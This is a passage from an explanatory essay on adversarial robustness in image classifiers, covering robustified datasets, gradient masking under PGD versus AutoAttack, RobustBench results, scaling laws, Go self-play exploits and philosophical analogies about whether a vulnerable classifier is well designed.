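The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because edited pictures differ from ordinary ones. Under attacks with a budget of 0.25, a network trained on a robustified set was robust on 77% of its training pictures, 62% of new pictures edited in the same way, and 48% of ordinary test pictures.

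In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ budgets. Their network, trained on robustified images, had a standard accuracy of 84.5%, close to the original result, but its robustness disappeared quickly as the budget grew.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training, ordinary pictures | Standard training, robustified pictures | Adversarial training |
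|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |

The team's explanation was that standard training picks up the fragile parts of robust patterns again. To test this, they repeated the editing procedure using the features of the network they had trained on robustified pictures. If that network had kept the robust features, the new pictures should have visibly resembled the class in their label. Most looked like the starting pictures instead, as happens when the features come from a standard network. The team judged this by eye rather than measuring it, so the result is only suggestive.

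### Attacks that do not need the gradient

Even the robustness in the second row of the first table may be partly an illusion. Ilyas and colleagues tried attacks of up to 2,500 rounds, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%, but all these attacks followed the gradient. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four network designs on their own robustified version of CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, not all of which use gradients. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every design scored below 1% under AutoAttack, although one of them scored 53% under PGD.

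They found the same problem in a dataset of their own, which they had optimised directly for robustness. Their method relies on kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new picture x from its similarity to each training picture:

$$\hat f(x) = K(x,X)^{\top}\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

X is the set of training pictures, Y is the set of their labels, and K measures how similar two pictures are. With a suitable K, the formula describes an infinitely wide neural network after training. Because the formula gives the trained model in one step, a computer can calculate how a small change to a training picture affects the model's prediction on an attacked picture. The method attacks a batch of pictures, adjusts the training set so that the model makes fewer errors on the attacked pictures, and repeats.

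On MNIST, one such model's accuracy under gradient attacks rose from 0.07% to 42.9%, while its standard accuracy fell by less than one point. Ordinary neural networks trained on the optimised pictures did even better against PGD. These are the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
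|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, robustified pictures | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, pictures optimised for robustness | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary pictures | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The PGD column falsely makes training on either dataset look better than adversarial training. Tsilivis and colleagues traced this error to overconfidence in the networks trained on edited data, which were extremely confident about nearly every test picture. Around the pictures these networks classified correctly, the loss became almost flat, so its gradient gave PGD no useful direction, even though a harmful change existed within the budget. On the pictures they misclassified, the loss kept growing. Adversarial training, by contrast, reduced the loss on both groups.

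A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in Ilyas and colleagues' test. Some resistance to smaller changes may therefore be real. However, the 42.2% that Crawford and colleagues measured at 3/255 also comes from a gradient attack, so it could be too high.

This weakens the claim that a network becomes robust once the fragile patterns are gone from its data. It does not affect the experiments with relabelled adversarial examples, which measure accuracy on unmodified pictures. The editing may leave fragile patterns in the pictures, or standard training on clean-looking data may produce new weaknesses. In either case, changing the data while keeping the standard objective did not make networks robust to strong attacks with perturbations of the usual size.

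### What adversarial training achieves and costs

Adversarial training changes the objective, and its gains in robustness do persist under AutoAttack. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under this attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network in each ranking, followed by two measures of the drawbacks of robustness. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

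| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy of top network | Standard accuracy of top network | Best standard accuracy of any ordinary network | Average loss against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
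| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The newest networks in these rankings date from 2024, so more robust ones may exist elsewhere.

The last column is the fairer measure of the loss of accuracy, because the best ordinary networks have different designs and some were trained on huge additional datasets. It is still approximate, because for about half of the networks Bunzel could find figures only for a related design. Using only exact matches reduces the average loss on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points and barely changes the other averages. The comparison may also understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust networks in the first row had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may have lacked.

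Experiments that hold the model design and data fixed give a cleaner estimate of the loss in standard accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.8%.

The loss in standard accuracy has shrunk over time. The average standard accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024. One robust network was 0.4 points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same design, although Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from published sources, so the two may have had different training recipes. Still, the loss clearly depends on how people train networks as well as on the pictures. That fits the view that current methods cause at least part of the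 trade-off.

The top network in each ranking uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a step that engineers add after adversarial training. A network's layers divide their outputs into channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. MeanSparse calculates each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, then removes small variations around the mean:

$$m(a) = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

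Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the threshold α is 0.25. If an attacker pushes a value from 0 to 0.2, the network resets it to 0, while a strong response of 2 passes through unchanged. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the step discards faint signals that an attacker could easily imitate. Flat stretches like these can also hide the gradient, as in the edited-data experiments, so it matters that the leaderboard's scores include attacks that don't need the gradient.

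### Would a larger network solve the problem?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much robustness would improve with more computing power. By their estimate, each adversarial training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update.

They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, which image generators had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

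$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. B and E are larger for lower-quality pictures.

According to the formula, when the pictures are good, N and D should increase at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record-holder was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million parameters and more training pictures reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the record-holder, which had 267 million parameters. The team's best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy. It trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.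 This agrees with theoretical results that robustness requires far more data than accuracy does.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on this benchmark would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the trend about a billionfold beyond the data. The exact figure is very uncertain, but the trend suggests that scaling up the current method is a very inefficient way to make networks robust.

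To find out why there might be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked pictures and then the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified only the attacked ones. On average, the people classified 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and each did at least 21% better on the originals.

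The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object in their label. Some had become ambiguous, and in 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most people chose the same class, one other than the original label. The budget of 8/255 therefore allows some changes that affect how people classify a picture, and a network should not ignore all of them. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

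If people classified all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is less impressive than it looks because three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the network rather than them, so the figure doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks aimed at people. A different network would have produced different attacked pictures, perhaps with a different share of invalid ones. A firmer result is that invalid pictures account for about 28% of the network's errors under attack. The other 1,902 errors were on pictures that still showed their original object well enough for at least some viewers to recognize it.

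Progress since then has been slow, with the leaderboard's top score at 75.3%. The leading networks also don't classify images the way people do. The 17 additional networks in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues all came from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on the same leaderboard.

### Beyond the usual attack

Robust accuracy at one budget says little about larger changes. The adversarially trained network in Crawford and colleagues' study classified 61.6% of test pictures correctly at 8/255, but 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. (These figures come from PGD with chosen target labels, so they aren't comparable with AutoAttack scores.)

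Adversarial training had made the network's predictive features harder to alter. It also gave some protection against adversarial bugs, which appeared at larger budgets than before. But once the budget was large enough, attacks mostly altered predictive features, as they do against a standard network. At a budget of 32/255, 3.5% of successful attacks left the sister networks' predictions nearly unchanged, compared with 36.6% at 8/255.

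It is hard to say how many of the errors at 32/255 are real failures, because people already found some attacked pictures invalid at 8/255.

Training a network against one kind of attack does not automatically protect it against others. Tramèr and Boneh's networks had higher error rates when they had to resist several kinds at once. Relying on robust features helped against ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, on most but not all of Mouton and colleagues' medical datasets. Bunzel warns that the leaderboard's scores may not reflect how networks cope with damaged pictures or with a shift in the kind of pictures they receive.

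Such a shift can reduce both accuracy and resistance to attack. The network trained on robustified pictures had about 14 points lower robust accuracy on ordinary test pictures than on edited ones, under the same attack budget. That shift was artificial and the attack was gradient-based, so the number may not carry over to photographs from a new camera or country. But adversarially trained networks also learn robustness from particular pictures, so a high score on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee robustness on pictures that look different.

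### An opponent in the training environment

Go programs show a similar limit outside vision. Many of them learn by self-play, playing a huge number of games against copies of themselves, so they train against an opponent that tries to win and improves as they do. Yet Wang and colleagues found that unusual opponents still beat strong programs, and Tseng and colleagues reported the same in 2024.

In self-play, a program's opponent is a copy of itself, which tends to choose moves that the program also rates highly. If both players rate a strategy poorly, neither will try it often, so the program gets little practice against it. An outside opponent may still use that strategy. Self-play thus prepares a program for the opponents that self-play produces, much as adversarial training prepares a network for the input changes within its budget.

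These defeats don't show that Go programs rely on non-robust features. An attack on such a feature doesn't change the correct answer, but a Go opponent changes the position by playing legal moves, which can also change the best reply. The program may instead misjudge positions it has rarely seen.

The program might also judge positions by a pattern that predicts the winner in self-play games but not in games against unusual opponents. Such a pattern would be closer to a predictive but fragile feature, although it would fail because the opponent changed, not because the board changed slightly. Either explanation could account for a lost game. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to identify the pattern behind the program's mistake and check whether that pattern predicts the winner in ordinary self-play games.

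## Is a vulnerable classifier well designed for its training environment?

Some image classifiers label ordinary photographs well but fail on slightly altered ones. Whether such a classifier is well designed depends on which images matter and what its makers wanted from it, and people who disagree about it are often applying different standards. Similarly, a Go program may win in self-play but lose to an unusual opponent. Whether it is a good program depends on which opponents matter and what its makers wanted.

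### Four standards for one classifier

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. It classified 95.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly, but none after an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Calling this classifier "well designed" could mean at least four things.

| Standard | A classifier meets it if | This classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | its average loss is low on new pictures from the training distribution | passes |
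| Best available design | no other classifier one could obtain does better on that distribution | fails on accuracy; whether vulnerability also counts against it is disputed |
| Purpose | it does what its makers wanted where they use it | depends on the use |
| Adaptability | it goes on responding suitably when its surroundings change | mostly fails |

If the network gave the correct label a probability of 99% on the pictures it got right and 1% on those it got wrong, its average loss would be about 0.23. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have an average loss of 2.3. Adversarial examples hardly affect this average, because ordinary collections of photographs contain almost none.

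Other networks are more accurate than the vulnerable ResNet-50 on the same test pictures, though some of them learned from much more data. It is harder to judge whether vulnerability makes it a worse design, because researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier can be equally accurate on real photographs. Even if someone found one, its average performance would be the same, so it would be better only if robustness mattered in its own right. Adversarial training made the same ResNet-50 design less accurate, so if only average performance counts, the vulnerable network is better than the adversarially trained one.

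Whether a classifier's vulnerability to attack matters depends on its purpose. Someone sorting holiday photographs has no attacker to worry about, but a website that uses a similar network to block banned pictures does, because some users gain by getting past it. Similarly, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) write in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, that attacks may be critical for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist who uses a model to estimate how a virus spreads.

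A classifier can also fail its purpose without an attacker. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by relying on hooks at the edges of the images, and was therefore likely to make mistakes in other clinics. A hook is easy to see, and a tiny change to the pixels would probably not hide it. It is a predictive feature that is robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, so removing the fragile patterns would not have solved the model's problem.

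The standard of **adaptability** comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who begins in *True Believers* (1981) with a thermostat, which senses one thing and switches another. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines adding an eye that can see people shivering, an ear, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it more sensitive to changes around it.

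Dennett calls the result a "two-way constraint" between device and environment. In any one state, the device works properly only in a very specific environment. But if someone moves it to a different environment, its sensors detect the change and put it into a new state that works there.

The ResNet-50 has specificity but not responsiveness. Its parameters suit small photographs of ten kinds of object, but they stay fixed after training, so it can't adapt to new surroundings. It assigns one of its ten labels to any input, much as Wallace's network for handwritten digits labelled a dress "8". Engineers can collect new pictures and retrain it, so the classifier and its engineers together do better by this standard than the classifier alone.

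### What can a user predict?

Dennett also distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore those details and assume it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires, as people often do to predict a chess computer's moves.

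The design stance predicts only designed behaviour. Dennett says we have to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum commentary on Dennett, connects such cases to distribution shift, the change in conditions that makes a model fail on new data.

A user who expects a picture of a dog to get the label "dog" is taking the design stance towards the classifier. This expectation is nearly always right for ordinary pictures but nearly always wrong for pictures altered by an attacker. Anyone can tell that a clock full of liquid helium is unlikely to work as designed, but an altered picture looks normal, so the user has no warning.

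The user could predict many of these errors from a different description of the design, namely that training produces networks that respond to every pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. The user would then expect a network to label a picture of a dog with a faint frog pattern "frog", and would expect other networks to do the same. Ordinary adversarial examples often do transfer between networks, but the bugs that Nakkiran designed almost never do. No general description of such networks would predict those bugs, so the user would have to examine the parameters of the particular network.

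If we extend Dennett's account to classifiers, many adversarial examples bring out designed behaviour, while bugs are closer to malfunctions. That doesn't make the design good. Dennett says the intentional stance works for thermostats because their designers made them easy to understand and control from that stance. A classifier that leads its users to expect the wrong behaviour lacks this merit, even if every pattern it uses is predictive.

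### Too smart or too dumb?

The case for calling the network well designed is that it meets its training objective. The loss rewards accurate labels on unmodified pictures, whether or not the network uses features that people notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes Ilyas and colleagues' view as being that gradient descent is "too smart", not "too dumb". The essay compares the network to a program that passes all its tests. If the tests didn't capture the behaviour people wanted, whoever wrote them is at fault.

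This argument is strong if accuracy on ordinary pictures is the only goal. In the earlier example with one robust and one fragile number, ignoring the fragile number made the classifier less accurate, so an engineer told only to maximise accuracy would be wrong to ignore it. The fact that people overlook a pattern doesn't count against it either, as we saw in Buckner's discussion of Quine.

But the same essay describes evidence that gradient descent can be "dumb". Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network could only draw an ellipsoid, a stretched or squashed sphere, as its boundary. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones, so its true error rate was very probably below about 3 in 10 million. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were the wrong length, with some ending inside the inner sphere and others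 outside the outer one, so the network would still mislabel some points on the spheres.

According to the essay, a person would not need a million points to notice that every point is exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre, though they would have to think of calculating the distance, since nobody can picture hundreds of dimensions. The network had learned a rough version of this simple rule, and testing on random points could not distinguish it from the exact rule. Skill at using subtle predictive patterns that people miss explains some adversarial examples, but it does not explain this network's.

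### What were the labels for?

The argument that a vulnerable classifier is not well designed starts from the labels. People labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures by what they saw in them, and someone who labelled a picture "dog" would have given the same label to a copy whose colour values differed by two levels out of 255. Their judgements therefore apply to far more pictures than the dataset contains, and nearly every picture in the test set has a very similar copy that the network labels differently than they would.

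On this view, an error under attack is an ordinary error about what the picture shows. Standard accuracy misses it because the test pictures come from the same narrow selection as the training pictures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, who similarly expects networks trained by gradient descent to fail on special inputs that look typical of the training data but break the labelling people intend "from outside the system".

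Freiesleben and Grote write that engineers would then have to separate legitimate predictive features from illegitimate ones, and causes from mere associations, and they consider both tasks extremely hard. Engineers can't tell from the training distribution which features are legitimate, because all of them predict the label there. For example, a model might predict COVID-19 partly from clinicians' handwritten notes on X-rays, but the notes won't be there when a hospital uses the model to make a diagnosis.

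Fragile patterns in photographs are more dependable than such notes. They still appear in new pictures taken under similar conditions, and they mislead only when someone alters them. They also helped Ilyas and colleagues' networks classify a later collection, so they were not limited to one set of photographs. A critic can show that using these patterns is illegitimate only by appealing to what people wanted the classifier to do.

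Both cases can be right because gradient descent and people each design part of a classifier. Gradient descent sets the parameters, and people choose the data, the loss and the use. If the loss ignores attacks, a network that uses fragile patterns is a success for gradient descent. Using that network to filter pictures from hostile uploaders would be a mistake by people who could have known it could be attacked. The evidence that gradient descent itself can fall short is the badly fitted ellipsoid and the constructed tasks in which it reaches a fragile network even though a robust, equally accurate one exists.

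### Selected traits and by-products

Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem when they ask why an organism has some trait. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with a cathedral in Venice whose dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on such arches gets spandrels, and the cathedral's artists made use of them. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, and the figures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect created the space for them.

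Gould and Lewontin accuse many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. *Tyrannosaurus* presumably used its tiny front legs for something, but that use doesn't explain why they were tiny. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs.

A trait can exist for at least three reasons. Natural selection may have favoured it, it may be a by-product of something else that selection favoured, or selection may have neither favoured nor opposed it. The third can happen, for example, when one variant of a gene becomes universal by chance, which Gould and Lewontin call random fixation.

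Training resembles natural selection in that it strengthens whatever lowers the loss. In this sense, a network's reliance on predictive but non-robust features is a selected trait, but the fragility of those features is not. In the two-number example, the loss on unmodified data would have been the same if the fragile number had been robust, so training neither favoured fragility nor opposed it. Defenders of the network tend to focus on the reliance, while critics tend to focus on the fragility.

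Interference between features is more like a spandrel, the space that arches under a dome necessarily leave between them. When a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units, some of the features' directions must overlap. The network benefits from the extra features, and the interference is a byproduct of representing them.

Bugs probably have several origins. In Nakkiran's black-and-white task, the network's fragility was a by-product of memorising wrong labels, which lowered its training loss. Other bugs may resemble neutral gene variants. They differ between networks with the same design and data, and standard training does nothing to remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss, removed many bugs in Crawford and colleagues' experiments, but this result is consistent with either origin.

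Gould and Lewontin also stress that an organism's architecture and development limit what selection can produce. The implicit bias of gradient descent is a similar constraint. In Vardi and colleagues' examples, a robust network and a fragile one both fit the training data, and gradient descent favoured the fragile one because its parameters were smaller.

Their warning about dividing an organism into traits also applies to features. They argue that treating the human chin as a separate thing leads to the opposite explanation of its origin from treating it as the result of two growth fields in the jaw. Goh's mixtures combine a robust, predictive part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. Training should favour only the predictive part, so calling the whole mixture "selected" would be misleading.

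Gould and Lewontin objected that people can always invent a plausible story about why a trait was useful. This objection is easier to answer for networks than for animals. The biologist Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests on three occasions, and found that the resident males attacked it less after the eggs had been laid. He reasoned that a rival is less of a threat by then. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the birds had learned to recognise the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

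Machine-learning researchers can run such checks by changing the data and training again. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, rebuilt their fixed-permutation set with perturbations that contained little that predicted the target class. A network trained on the new set no longer did better than chance on ordinary pictures. This is direct evidence that what networks learn from such perturbations depends on whether the perturbations contain a useful signal.

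### When a reliable cue starts to mislead

Animals also rely on cues that can stop working. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how, when people suddenly alter an environment, a cue that used to guide an animal to a good outcome may no longer do so. An animal that keeps following that cue is in an evolutionary trap.

Mayflies are a well-documented case. They lay their eggs in water, which they find by its reflected light. This light is horizontally polarised, meaning that it vibrates mostly horizontally, whereas direct sunlight vibrates in many directions. According to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, shallow water is the main natural source of polarised visible and ultraviolet light. So for most of the mayfly's history, polarisation was highly predictive of water.

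Asphalt and shiny black paint polarise light in the same way as water. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports observations at a bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Female mayflies flying upstream were following the polarised light reflected from the river, and the bridge interrupted it. The bridge's lamps also attracted them, and huge numbers laid their eggs on the dry road. Earlier observers had counted 1.5 million mayflies on one lit road in a single night. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* describes the same error on black cars, where each batch of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs soon dries out and dies.

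An experiment with dark surfaces supports polarisation, rather than darkness alone, as the cause of the mistake. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, smooth black plastic attracted the most mayflies of a related species. A matt black surface with the fine texture of a rose petal polarises light only weakly, and it attracted almost none.

A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road makes a mistake like that of a network that labels a dog "frog" because of a faint frog pattern. Each responds to a cue that is present without the thing it used to indicate. Few people would conclude from this that the mayfly is badly adapted to rivers. It is adapted to the environment it evolved in but not to one with roads, and defenders of Ilyas and colleagues say something similar about the network.

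The parallel is weaker in other respects. The mayfly treats a road like a river, though they look quite different to us, whereas the network classifies an adversarial example differently from the original picture, though the two look the same to us. Mayflies also have no makers, so they can't fail to serve a maker's purpose as a network can.

The biggest difference is that nobody built the bridge to deceive mayflies. An accidental trap catches an animal only if the misleading cue happens to occur where the animal lives, but an attacker can search for a failure that chance would almost never produce. Gilmer and colleagues' ellipsoid network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet an attacker can use the wrong axes of its boundary to find points it misclassifies.

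Deliberate traps for pests are a closer comparison. Robertson et al. (2017) review how people use evolutionary traps against invasive and unwanted species, and recommend making the traps more effective by, for example, strengthening the animals' preference for the bait. But pest controllers have to learn what attracts an animal by observing it, while someone with a copy of a network can calculate which change to each pixel will raise the network's loss.

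Animals can sometimes evolve out of a trap, but Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population may die out if it becomes too small before it adapts. A trained classifier doesn't adapt unless someone retrains it. A road doesn't change its surface when mayflies learn to avoid it, but attackers can look for new weaknesses in a retrained classifier.

### Is robustness part of fit?

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness in a way that helps with this question. A robustness claim needs a target, which is the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, which is the thing that changes. It also needs a range of changes to the modifier and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In symbols, the target T is robust if

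$$d_T\big(T,\;T|_{do(M=m)}\big)\;\le\;\alpha_T \quad\text{for every } m \in D_M$$

M is the modifier, D_M is the range of changes, and α_T is the tolerance. do(M=m) means setting M to m, and d_T measures how far this moves the target.

For the ResNet-50, let the target be its accuracy and the modifier be the test pictures. The range includes every change with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, and the tolerance is 20 percentage points. With standard training, accuracy falls by 95.3 points, so the network is not robust. With adversarial training, it falls from 90.8% to 70.9%, or 19.9 points, so that network just qualifies. With a tolerance of 10 points, it would fail at this budget but pass at a budget of 0.25, where its accuracy falls by 8.3 points. (A stronger attack might lower these accuracies further.)

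A classifier that labels every picture "dog" meets any tolerance for lost accuracy, because its accuracy is 10% before and after the attack. Robustness is therefore worth having only in a model that is already accurate. Freiesleben and Grote treat good performance on new data from the training distribution as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

Robustness depends on a range of changes and a tolerance that the user chooses, because no model performs well under every possible change. For instance, a model that supports medical decisions needs a stricter tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Fit is also relative, since it depends on a stated environment and purpose. Robustness and fit overlap when the stated environment includes the chosen changes.

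There is a good argument that being well designed for an environment nearly always includes some robustness. Real environments vary, so a model that works only under the exact conditions of its training suits hardly any of them. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed an eye disease as well as certified specialists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the pictures because the lighting was poor. Its lack of robustness made it a poor fit for those clinics. The same reasoning covers tiny pixel changes if the labels were meant to record what a picture shows, since an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog.

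The opposing argument is that fit, unlike robustness, depends on how often each situation occurs. Freiesleben and Grote point out that every situation within the stated range counts equally toward robustness, so a classifier that fails in one very unlikely case is not robust. Guarding against unlikely cases can make a design worse in common ones, as when adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.5 points. The later invention of asphalt did not make medieval mayflies any worse adapted to their rivers. Likewise, vulnerability to attack does no harm if nobody ever attacks the classifier, so requiring robustness anyway demands more than fit.

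This second argument has a limit, which we can estimate from the accuracies of the two ResNet-50s. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.5 has altered a share q of the pictures. The standard network classifies 95.3% of the untouched pictures correctly and none of the altered ones. The adversarially trained network classifies 90.8% and 70.9% correctly. The two are equally accurate overall when

$$95.3\,(1-q) = 90.8\,(1-q) + 70.9\,q$$

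which gives a q of about 6%. If attacks are more common than that, the adversarially trained network is the better fit by average accuracy alone. If each error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about one picture in 1,600.

So when attacks occur at a known rate, robustness is already part of fit, and we need no separate worst-case standard to see its value. In practice the rate is hard to know, because it depends on the classifier. Freiesleben and Grote describe environments that adapt to a model, such as loan applicants who make small transactions to improve their credit scores. If we write D(θ) for the distribution that a model with parameters θ meets once people respond to it, the average loss that matters is

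$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

whereas standard training uses a fixed distribution D. A website may see no adversarial pictures before it installs its filter and many afterwards, precisely because they work. Their absence from the training data is then no evidence that the filter will fit its environment.

Robustness is part of how well such a filter fits its environment, but only robustness to the changes that people will actually make. An uploader who wants to get past the filter has no reason to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Cropping the picture, recolouring it or adding a visible patch may work just as well. Freiesleben and Grote cite an attack in which a coloured patch placed in the scene disrupted the vision system of self-driving cars.
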